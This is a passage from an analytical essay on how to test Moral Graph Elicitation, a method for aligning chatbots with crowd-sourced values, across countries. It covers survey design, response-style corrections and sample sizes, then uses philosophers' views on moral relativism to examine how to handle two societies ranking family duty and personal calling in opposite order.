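where B is the variance of the countries' averages and W is the variance among people within a country. If the share is small, an American and a Nigerian chosen at random will differ only slightly more than two Americans would. A single national sample is then a much better guide to the rest of the world than critics of the American trial assume.

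However, majority votes can give opposite results in countries that differ only slightly. Suppose that a tenth of the variation in support for an arrow lies between countries, and that support follows a bell curve both within and between them. The table shows how often a national majority would reject the arrow.

| Yes votes in the average country | Countries where most people vote no |
|---|---|
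| 55% | 35% |
| 60% | 22% |
| 70% | 6% |
| 80% | Under 1% |

So a national sample is a safe guide to value upgrades that win easily but a poor one when the vote is close. The American trial's 2024 rule accepted both kinds because it required only a majority.

Conformity was the exception in Fischer and Schwartz's study, the only group of values that looked like a good candidate for a difference between cultures. Schwartz's conformity covers obedience, politeness, honouring one's parents and self-discipline, so the parenting arrows are the first place to look for a reversal.

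People who agree about values in general may also disagree about particular cases. Yao and colleagues found that people's questionnaire answers only weakly predicted which values they put first in a particular situation, and that priorities could reverse from one topic to another. Every arrow in a moral graph applies to a specific context, so it is more like the situations in Yao's study than like Schwartz's questionnaires.

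Research on AI safety gives a rough idea of how many arrows cultures might disagree about. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026), a Google DeepMind analysis published in July, examined datasets in which people judge whether material is safe. In six datasets, a rater's cultural zone helped to explain the ratings even after the researchers accounted for age, gender and ethnicity. They estimated that roughly 10% of the items were likely to pass as safe if the raters did not represent enough cultures. If the same share applied to arrows, about ten in a graph of 100 would look settled in one country but be disputed elsewhere. This is only a rough guess for planning, because judging safety is a different task from judging wisdom.

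### Who takes part

A test could start with Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates, which the designers gave as examples. It could repeat the American trial at the same time, because opinions and chatbots have both changed since 2023.

Recruiting online would be quick but can produce unrepresentative samples. For *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), Atari, Haidt and colleagues used commercial online panels to survey about 205 people in each of 19 countries, with targets for age, gender and politics. The Nigerian sample was still 77% Christian, although about half of Nigerians are Muslim, and only 38% of the Peruvian sample were women. People in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa all answered in English.

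Answers varied widely by religion. On a five-point scale of concern with purity, Muslims across the survey averaged 3.94, Christians 3.21 and people with no religion 2.45. So a graph made by English-speaking Christians in Lagos might look strange to a Hausa-speaking Muslim in Kano.

A survey without such targets can be much more lopsided. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes one open to any adult, in which 114 of the 132 participants had a European cultural background and 94 were under 35.

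Researchers can give more weight to votes from people they have too few of, but this costs precision. Suppose that educated city-dwellers make up 80% of a panel and 40% of the country. Each of their votes would count as half a vote, and each vote from anyone else would count as three. The number of equally weighted votes that would be just as informative is

effective votes = (Σw)² / Σw²

where w is the weight of each vote. For 93 votes with these weights, the answer is about 47. Weighting also assumes that the few villagers who join online panels think like the many who don't.

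A better test would recruit half of each country's voters in person, from villages and poorer districts, and have a local interviewer read the stories aloud. Snarey's review of Kohlberg's stages found its sharpest divide between villages and cities, and Haidt, Koller and Dias found larger differences between classes than between countries. With both groups in every country, researchers could see whether farmers in Iowa vote more like farmers in Nigeria or graduates in Chicago.

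They would also have to decide who belongs to a country. Besides nationality, Yao and colleagues considered ethnicity, length of residence, main language, family background and how people described themselves. The choice matters most in the Emirates, where roughly nine in ten residents are foreigners. A sample of residents and a sample of Emiratis could produce very different graphs, so both would be worth having.

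### Who writes the cards, and how to translate "wiser"

If voters in Kano read cards and stories from the American trial, researchers will learn whether those voters accept American ideas of growth, but not what ideas they would have put forward themselves. So each country should produce its own cards from interviews in its own languages. Local interviewers and writers should produce at least some of the cards and stories. Using a Chinese chatbot would not be enough to make the Chinese cards local, because Haslett and colleagues found that Chinese models also answer moral questions more like Americans.

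Writers elsewhere may not set the same values against each other. Atari and colleagues mapped which moral concerns tend to go together in each country. In their American sample, care and equality formed one cluster, while loyalty, authority, purity and proportionality (the idea that people should get what they earn) formed another. In 16 of the 19 other countries, all six belonged to a single cluster. An American writer might therefore tell a story about leaving authority behind for care, while a Kenyan writer might see no need to choose between them.

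Voters in every country should then judge stories from all the countries. This would show whether they favour value upgrades from their own country. It would also let Americans reject other countries' ideas of wisdom, which they couldn't do in the original trial because they judged only American stories.

Researchers would also have to translate the question. The Japanese word *kashikoi* can mean "wise" or "clever", so a reader might apply it to a narrator who has become cleverer but not wiser. Atari and colleagues had a company translate their questionnaire and independent bilingual researchers check the results, which should catch plain mistakes. Yet people in different countries responded differently to the statement that the body is like a temple with something sacred inside. A correct translation doesn't guarantee that a sentence measures the same thing in every country.

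After asking whether the narrator became wiser, researchers could ask a second question that puts the designers' definition into ordinary words: "In situations like this, does this person still need the old value?" If two countries disagree only on the first question, the word "wiser" may be causing the disagreement. If they disagree on both, they probably disagree about the change itself. The second question would also be useful in English, since nobody knows whether the American voters used "wiser" as the designers meant it.

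### Questions that people actually ask

The American trial's question about the weapons carried at the Capitol would mean little to people in Kano. The other two questions, about abortion and homework, may also be far from what Nigerians or Emiratis most want to ask a chatbot. A local list might include whether to lend a cousin money again, or whether to take a job abroad when one's parents are getting old.

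Yao and colleagues have a careful way of finding such questions. They gathered candidates from real conversations with chatbots and from earlier datasets, then used the language model GPT-5.2 to remove any that were purely factual or unrealistic. Participants then answered only the questions they rated at least 4 for importance in their culture, for realism and for how much their culture's answer would differ from those of other cultures.

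That last condition suits a study of cultural differences but would bias a test of neutrality. If researchers keep only questions on which people expect their culture to be unusual, they will probably find more disagreement than exists in ordinary use. A fair test would draw some questions at random from real conversations in each country and let local people nominate others, without asking whether the answers are distinctive. Researchers could also take dilemmas from an open call that Microsoft Research ran until August 2026, though the call invited researchers, whose questions may differ from those of a farmer.

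Cards from one country's questions might still be useful in another. Klingefjord and colleagues tested something similar by mixing cards written for a participant's own question with cards written for the other two. Participants chose cards for their own question 38.2% of the time and cards for the others 38.3% of the time, which the researchers took as a sign that the values apply to new situations. But if a card written for a question about the Capitol riot works equally well for one about a pregnant girl, the card may just be vague, and people in different countries can agree on a vague card while imagining different advice.

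### Telling a reluctant yes from a reversal

National habits in answering surveys may have affected Atari and colleagues' results. Their questionnaire, a revision of the long-used moral foundations questionnaire, splits fairness into equality and proportionality and asks people how well 36 statements describe them. Japan had the lowest average of the 19 countries on five of the six foundations. Japanese respondents may care less about those five foundations, or they may avoid strong answers.

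One remedy is to subtract each country's average across all six foundations. The table does this for purity.

| Country | Average of six foundations | Purity | Purity minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.91 | 3.80 | −0.11 |
| Japan | 2.73 | 2.63 | −0.10 |
| New Zealand | 3.22 | 2.58 | −0.64 |

Japan looks like New Zealand on the raw scores but like Nigeria after the subtraction. Either picture could be right, because the subtraction also removes any real difference in how much people care about morality in general. All 36 statements are worded so that agreement means more concern, so we can't tell from the answers which is right. Purity was also the one foundation that failed the researchers' test of whether averages are comparable across countries. The problem doesn't invalidate every survey, since Fischer and Schwartz ruled out response style as an explanation of their findings.

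A vote on stories can do better if each story also exists in reverse, as in the test with discipline and curiosity. For country c and arrow a, a simple model of the vote is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = y_c ± (b_a + s_ca)

with a plus sign for the original story and a minus sign for the reversed one. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of a yes, where p is the share of people who say yes, and it equals 0 when p is 50%. The first term, y_c, is how readily people in the country say yes to any story. Then b_a is how strongly the average country favours the arrow, and s_ca is the country's own shift on that arrow.

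Subtracting the reversed story's result from the original's removes y_c. Half of the difference is b_a + s_ca, the country's verdict on the arrow, which supports the arrow if positive and reverses it if negative. The table shows this calculation for three invented countries.

| Country | Readiness to say yes (y) | Verdict on the arrow (b + s) | Yes to original | Yes to reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
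| A | 0.3 | 1.1 | 80% | 31% |
| B | −1.1 | 1.1 | 50% | 10% |
| C | 0.4 | −0.4 | 50% | 69% |

People in B agree with people in A but are more reluctant to say yes, while people in C favour the upgrade in the opposite direction. Researchers who used only the original story would miss this difference because they would see the same split in B and C.

Without reversed stories, researchers would have to estimate y_c from a country's average over all the arrows. That has the same weakness as the subtraction for Japan. If people in a country truly rejected most of the American arrows, researchers would mistake their disagreement for a general reluctance to say yes.

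If one of the two stories is better written, the difference in quality affects b_a and could even reverse an arrow. But a better story should help about equally in every country, provided the translations preserve its quality, so it would have much less effect on s_ca. The test is therefore more reliable at showing that two countries differ than at showing which one favours the arrow and which opposes it.

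### How many votes it would take

Suppose that 70% of Americans and 50% of Nigerians would say yes to a story. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm where there is none. The number of votes they need in each country is

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5)]² / (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 93

where 0.6 is the average of the two proportions. A graph of 100 arrows then needs 9,300 votes per country, or 3,100 people who each judge three stories. The American trial averaged 15 votes per arrow at most.

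Including reversed stories need not raise the number of votes needed. Suppose 70% of Americans say yes to one version and 30% to the other, while 50% of Nigerians say yes to each. Then about 45 votes on each version, or 90 in all, are enough. The original trial matched stories to each person's own value, so researchers should assign them at random in this test.

With four countries, the 2023 budget of $50,000 would come to about $4 for each of 12,400 people. That might just pay for 15 minutes of each person's time online, but not for an interviewer to travel to a village. It makes more sense to start with a smaller test. Twenty arrows would need 620 people per country, and researchers could choose the arrows in advance to include several about obedience, faith and family. Samples the size of those used by Atari and colleagues, about 205 people per country, would be enough for only six arrows.

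Testing many arrows also produces false alarms. If two countries agreed perfectly about all 100, a 5% threshold would still flag about five as different. Dividing the threshold by 100 would nearly always prevent false alarms, but it would raise the requirement to about 223 votes per arrow, or 7,400 people per country.

A second round of voting would need fewer people. Suppose ten of the 100 arrows really differ by 20 points, in line with the share of sensitive items that Saakyan and colleagues found. The first round would flag about eight of them, plus four or five by chance. Fresh votes on those 12 or 13 arrows would take about 390 more people per country and would confirm six of the ten real differences, usually with no false ones, but miss the other four. Saakyan and colleagues also found that language models can help identify the items that most need human raters from different cultures,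 so a model might suggest which arrows need extra votes, though people would still have to cast them.

### Which results would count for neutrality, and which against

Researchers should state before the vote which results would change their minds. The strongest support for neutrality would be if nearly every upgrade were clearly endorsed in every country, by villagers as well as graduates, and if this held for stories by writers from all the countries. Upgrades about obedience and faith should count most, since earlier research gives the most reason to expect disagreement between cultures there.

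To claim that countries agree, researchers should show that any remaining gap between them is too small to matter. Failing to find a difference would not be enough. With 93 votes in each of two countries and 70% saying yes in both, the margin of error on the gap is about 13 percentage points either way. Showing that a gap is too small to matter usually takes more votes than finding a large one.

The strongest evidence against neutrality would be an arrow that voters clearly endorse in one country and clearly reject in another. The reversal should recur in the second round and with both wordings of the question, and it should persist after voters learn the relevant facts about life in the other country, such as how much depends on a single school exam. One such arrow would show that the direction of growth is not always the same. If a dozen arrows all ran from duty towards self-expression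 in America and the other way elsewhere, that would support the suspicion that the American graph reflects a liberal ideal of maturity.

Published scores can make a weaker preference look like the opposite preference. The Moral Machine, an online experiment, asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) reproduces its scores for sparing more people over fewer: 0.68 for the United States, 0.53 for Mexico, 0.21 for China and 0.00 for Japan. Japan scored zero because its preference for sparing more people was the weakest of 117 countries, not because the Japanese would rather save fewer. If 80% of Americans and 60% of Japanese accepted an arrow, it would still appear in both countries' graphs, and a chatbot trained on either graph could give the same advice.

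Agreement would also need interpretation, because it could come from shared exposure to American culture. A student in Shanghai who grew up with American films may find the astronomy story convincing for the same reason as a student in Ohio. Older villagers with less exposure to those films would be a better check. If they accepted the arrow too, it would be much harder to argue that Americans had simply taught the rest of the world what growth looks like.

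## When two societies rank the same two values in opposite order

Suppose a parent writes to a chatbot about a 17-year-old daughter. The family has decided she will become a pharmacist, but she wants to design stage sets instead. A crowd from each of two societies votes on which value should guide the reply. Crowd A judges "following one's own calling" wiser than "honouring one's parents", and crowd B judges the reverse. Assume the translations are good and both crowds have read stories in both directions, so the reversal is real.

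When two societies rank the same two values in opposite order, both may be right, because in Moral Graph Elicitation a value upgrade holds only for a particular context, and the two crowds may be judging different situations. If they are judging the same situation, it seems that at least one must be wrong about which change is progress.

### Who will support the parents?

Klingefjord and colleagues call some conflicts between values "illusory" because the values apply in different contexts. They write that people disagree partly because one lives in a city and another in a small town, or because one is single and another has a family of 12.

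Suppose society A has state pensions, and a stage designer who fails at 30 can retrain as a pharmacist. In society B, which has no pensions, parents spend their savings on a child's education and expect to live on the child's salary. The parent mentions none of this, so voters fill in the details from what they know, and the two crowds picture different families.

That alone can produce opposite majorities. If q is the share of voters who picture parents with a pension, then

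vote for calling = q × (support when the parents have a pension) + (1 − q) × (support when they will depend on her)

Let q be 90% in crowd A and 10% in crowd B. The table shows two hypothetical ways the crowds could reach the same overall votes.

| | Parents have a pension | Parents will depend on her | Overall vote for calling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same values, crowd A | 85% | 20% | 79% |
| Same values, crowd B | 85% | 20% | 27% |
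| Different values, crowd A | 80% | 65% | 79% |
| Different values, crowd B | 40% | 25% | 27% |

Researchers who saw only the last column couldn't tell these possibilities apart without mentioning the pension in the story and holding the vote again. If the crowds share the same values, the graph should then contain two arrows. One would mark following one's calling as wiser "when the parents can support themselves", and the other would mark honouring one's parents as wiser "when the parents will depend on the child". Both crowds would accept both arrows, and neither would have been wrong in the first vote.

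Explaining this result does not require moral relativism. In *What is Moral Relativism?*, Gilbert Harman (1978) gives the example of drivers who keep left in England and right in France. They may all be following the same principle of driving on the side that law and custom require. Shelly Kagan makes a similar point about food in *Answering Moral Skepticism*. Someone short of calcium should eat dairy products and someone who is lactose intolerant should avoid them, yet there is a right answer for each person.

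Harman includes customs about family responsibility among these differences in situation. If everyone in society B counts on their children for support in old age, parents who never saved for it weren't careless, and a daughter who refuses to support them breaks an arrangement they relied on. People in society A could accept that this matters, because they also think it wrong to let down someone who has relied on you.

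### "In society B" as a context

If the crowds have different values, they still disagree after everyone has learned about the pension. A determined defender of the method could remove even this conflict by changing the labels. The crowds' arrows conflict because they share a context, which comes first in each line below, before the less wise value and the wiser one:

- (when a child refuses the family's choice of career, honouring one's parents, following one's calling)
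- (when a child refuses the family's choice of career, following one's calling, honouring one's parents)

Adding "in society A" to one context and "in society B" to the other removes the conflict from the graph. But labels like these could remove any disagreement, even one within a society, since a label could name a region or a single household. A graph without conflicts would then no longer be evidence that anyone agreed.

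Naming the society as the context can also reconcile rankings made at different times. If crowd B changed its mind in ten years, its old arrow would remain correct for "society B in 2026" and its new one would be correct for "society B in 2036", so nobody could say that people in B had learned anything. Because Klingefjord and colleagues describe the moral graph as a map of moral learning, they can't let the name of a society count as a context.

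They need a rule for what does count, and Harman's definition of relativism suggests one. He says two people are subject to ultimately different moral demands if a demand applies to one but not the other, and no further moral demand on both of them explains why, given their situations. By analogy, a context should count if some value that both crowds accept explains why it makes a difference. "When the parents will depend on the child" passes, because both crowds think people shouldn't abandon those who rely on them. "In society B" fails because it doesn't say what matters about B, and the fact that matters should be the context instead. A quick check is whether the label could also apply to a family in society A, as "when the parents will depend on the child" could to a family there without a pension.

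Even a committed relativist has reason to reject the label. In *Foundations for Moral Relativism* (2013), the American philosopher David Velleman considers a similar move, the claim that needing shelter and being an Mbuti is a reason to build a lean-to, while needing shelter and being a Kikuyu is a reason to build a hut. He replies that this isn't relativism, because members of both peoples could accept both statements. In his view, a person's community determines which facts count as reasons but isn't itself one of those facts.

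A label such as "when the daughter grew up putting her family first" is harder to judge. It could apply to a family in either society, but people in A may think she needs to outgrow this upbringing, while people in B may think she was lucky to have it. The label then repeats the dispute. Researchers could ask both crowds whether this upbringing changes which value is wiser, and split the context only if both say it does.

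### Harman and implicit agreements

Two crowds might accept all the same facts and still vote in opposite directions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) notes that people attribute relativism to others far more often than they claim to hold it themselves, and names Harman and David Wong as its most prominent defenders.

Harman set out his version in a 1975 paper, which has since appeared in Spanish as *Una defensa del relativismo moral* (2015). He argues that morality comes from implicit agreements, in which each member of a group intends to follow certain principles on the understanding that the others will too. To say what someone ought to do is then to relate four things:

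ought(person, act, considerations, shared attitudes)

Everyone accepts that what you ought to do depends on the considerations. You ought to attend a meeting, considering that you promised to, but you ought to go to a man's funeral, considering that you are his only living relative. Harman is a relativist only because he thinks it also depends on shared attitudes. A moral graph records the considerations in the context and has no separate place for the attitudes, so someone who writes "in society B" as a context is putting the attitudes where the considerations belong.

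On Harman's view, a daughter who shares B's agreement ought to honour her parents, and one who shares A's ought to follow her calling. But the daughter in this case wants to refuse. If she doesn't share the attitudes behind B's rule, her neighbours can't properly tell her she ought to obey it. Crowd B's arrow therefore holds only for daughters who already accept B's rule, and the daughter the parent asked about may not.

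Harman also thinks people can criticise an agreement from within. If B lets sons refuse a career but not daughters, or teaches that it is wrong to waste a talent, people in B may have reasons of their own to change the rule. And he thinks agreements emerge from bargaining between people with unequal power. He argues that this explains why most people consider it more important not to harm others than to help them. Rich and poor both gain from a ban on harm, but the rich would lose from a strong duty to help. Parents who control the money and the house can likewise get better terms than their children, so such bargaining would tend to produce a duty to obey them. That is a reason not to treat a majority's support for the duty as evidence of wisdom.

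His relativism covers only judgments about what a particular person ought to do, so people in society A can still call B's whole arrangement unjust.

### Wong and the limits set by human needs

Wong, an American philosopher who also writes about Confucianism, argues in *Natural Moralities* (2006) that there is more than one true morality but that many moralities are false. He thinks morality has to sustain cooperation and help individuals flourish, and that human needs limit how it can do so. Any adequate morality, in his view, must include a norm of returning good for good in some fitting way. It must also allow people to set priorities among their aims and act on them with some chance of success. Within these limits, groups can share values but rank them differently, as crowds A and B do.

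Wong would accept B's ranking if the daughter could still form aims of her own and act on them, perhaps by designing sets for an amateur theatre, but not if her parents locked her in her room until she gave in. He would reject A's ranking if it meant that she owed nothing to the people who had raised her. If both societies stay within these limits, both arrows are acceptable, and neither marks progress over the other. In *Moral Relativism and Pluralism*, Wong (2023) again bases his argument on a comparison between traditions that prize relationships and traditions that prize autonomy.

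In his review of the 2006 book, the philosopher Christopher Gowans points out that a universalist can explain much of this variety too. One general principle may require different things in different circumstances, or may permit either choice. Wong replies that human nature leaves some priorities open and that groups have to settle them to cooperate. This is more convincing for rules that everyone in a country must share, such as which side of the road to drive on, than for decisions about children's careers, which neighbouring families can handle differently and still cooperate.

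Wong's argument starts from "moral ambivalence", which people feel when they see that an opponent is reasonable and become less sure that their own view is uniquely right. Gowans doubts that many people feel it. Researchers could find out by asking each voter whether a reasonable, well-informed person could have voted the other way. If most people in both crowds said yes, they would already accept part of Wong's position.

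### Velleman and the way to Washington Square

Velleman compares moral claims with directions to a place. Someone walking south on Fifth Avenue in New York reaches Washington Square by going straight ahead, and someone walking north has to turn back. It makes no sense to ask which directions are correct without specifying where a person is and which way they are facing. He thinks it also makes no sense to ask whether an act is wrong without specifying a community.

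According to Velleman, a community supplies this direction because people need to understand one another, so they settle on ordinary ways of feeling and acting. A consideration counts as a reason because it fits with these. A daughter in B who turns down pharmacy has to explain herself in terms her relatives recognise. In A, a daughter who became a pharmacist just because her parents chose it might puzzle her friends.

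Velleman does allow for progress, since he thinks some communities are better than others at helping their members make sense of themselves and each other, although he doesn't regard this as a moral ranking. But he thinks that where a community's reasons lead depends on where it started, so two equally advanced societies may never converge. If he is right, the designers can't count on further moral learning to make A's and B's arrows point the same way, and a single model that everyone considers wise may be impossible on this question.

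Velleman's account doesn't fit well with what voters seem to mean. Antti Kauppinen (2015), in a review of *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, argues that people usually offer reasons they expect any reasonable person to accept. A voter in A who says the daughter became wiser probably doesn't mean "wiser for people like us". Kauppinen also denies that a practice is justified just because it is ordinary, since the ordinary way of arresting people in some places may be brutal.

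The two philosophers also disagree about whether the crowds are judging the same act. Velleman argues that different cultures recognise different kinds of action. Russian, for example, has a separate word, *vranyo*, for an untruth that the listener only pretends to believe. In B, refusing a career might similarly count as leaving the family, an act that people in A don't recognise. Kauppinen replies that acts can share the features that matter morally, whatever people call them. Both crowds can ask who gets hurt when the daughter refuses, and whether she misled anyone about her plans.

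### If one crowd is mistaken

A universalist thinks the question has an answer even if one society never accepts it. Either crowd could be mistaken. People in B, where parents make the rules, may give too little thought to the 40 years the daughter will spend behind a counter, or people in A may have forgotten how much parents give up and how lonely old age can be. Both crowds are mistaken if neither value is wiser and a good family could choose either.

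Universalism fits best with how people argue about values, but the votes can't show which society is mistaken, so universalists need other evidence. MacIntyre, who also rejected relativism, would look for a problem that people in one society can't solve by their own standards but people in the other can.

The designers define what it means for a person to consider one value wiser than another, but not whether that person is right, so their definition is compatible with all of these views. Under each view, though, A's arrow is weaker than it looked before B voted. Relativists would say it holds at most for people who share A's outlook, and the universalist has lost the main reason for trusting it, because an equally informed crowd voted the other way.

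### What Moral Graph Elicitation does with the conflict

Klingefjord and colleagues first look for a third value that both sides consider wiser than their own, which here might be "deciding together as a family". If both crowds drew arrows to it from calling and from honouring one's parents, it would rank highest in both societies, and their disagreement about the order of the other two would hardly matter. This is the method's best answer to the problem, but researchers would still have to check that both crowds mean the same thing by "deciding together". They could ask what should happen if the family talks all summer and still disagrees. Crowd A might say the daughter should decide, while crowd B might leave the decision to her parents.

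If no third value works, the team leaves the pair out of the graph. But pooling the two crowds could hide the conflict, just as a national total could hide one between Republicans and Democrats. If equal numbers of voters came from A and B, 52.5% of the pool would favour calling, and the 2024 majority rule would draw A's arrow. If 60% of the voters came from B, only 47% would favour calling, and the rule would not draw that arrow. The researchers should therefore count the crowds separately before combining them.

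If the team keeps both arrows, they form the smallest possible cycle, from honouring one's parents to calling and back. PageRank would give two values that point only to each other equal scores, so it couldn't rank one above the other. Klingefjord and colleagues expect cycles where a question is fundamentally about power, with a winner and a loser. They say their process "has no answer" to such cycles, and suggest separate personalised models or another method, such as voting. In the trial, they ignored the arrows in the one small cycle they found.

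Separate models would suit the disagreement between the societies, since people in A lose little if people in B get different advice. They would be much less suitable for the disagreement within the family. If the parent's model ranks honouring one's parents higher and the daughter's ranks following a calling higher, each of them will go into the family discussion with advice that supports their own side.

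Voting would bring back the method the designers set out to avoid, and would do so on the questions where people disagree most. Someone would also have to decide who votes. If A has 50 million people and B has 500 million, a vote of everyone would give calling 31%, and B would win. If each society had one vote, they would tie.

### A family that belongs to both societies

Now suppose the parents grew up in B and moved to A before their daughter was born. They will have a pension from A, but they also send money to her grandmother in B, who has no pension. The daughter has lived in A all her life and loves her grandmother.

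Relativists say little about such families, although there are millions of them. To simplify his argument, Velleman assumes that each person belongs to exactly one community, though he admits in a note that this is false. Gowans uses the example of Confucian families in the United States to challenge Wong. If the truth of a moral judgment depends on a group's norms, and these families belong to two groups with conflicting norms, Wong needs to explain which norms apply. If everyone has their own mixture of groups, his view could imply that each person has a private moral truth. Harman does address people who accept two moralities, and mentions Antigone, who in Sophocles' play must choose between burying her brother and obeying the king. He says that conflicting judgments about such a person can both be true, but that won't help the parent decide what to do.

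In the system that Klingefjord and colleagues sketch, a language model would decide which context applies by reading the conversation, writing a phrase that describes the context and looking for similar phrases on the graph's arrows. If "in society B" were one of those phrases, the model would have to guess which society the family belongs to, perhaps from a surname or the language of the message. A parent writing in B's language and a daughter writing in A's could then get different answers.

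Letting a person choose the society wouldn't be much better. The parent, who is typing, would probably choose B, while the daughter would choose A, each to get the answer they prefer. The company that runs the chatbot could use the family's address to decide, but then moving house could change what the daughter owed her grandmother.

Defining contexts by facts rather than by society avoids most of this difficulty. A chatbot can ask whether anyone will depend on the daughter's income, whether she could train as a pharmacist later and whether she has made any promises. The parent and the daughter can each correct the answers, and neither has to say which society the family belongs to. If the grandmother needs $100 a month, the daughter may be able to send it from a stage designer's wages. The voters should also help decide which facts count as contexts.

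If the family still disagrees once the facts are clear, the chatbot should say that thoughtful people rank these values differently, and give the best reasons on each side. People in B could object that this already favours A, because it treats a duty as one option among several. They have a point, and no wording will fully answer it. But Klingefjord and colleagues note that the best values for a language model may differ from the best values for a person in the same situation. Many people in B might want the daughter to obey her parents and still not want a machine to tell her to. Researchers could ask both crowds that question separately, and might find more agreement about how a chatbot should behave than about what the daughter should do.
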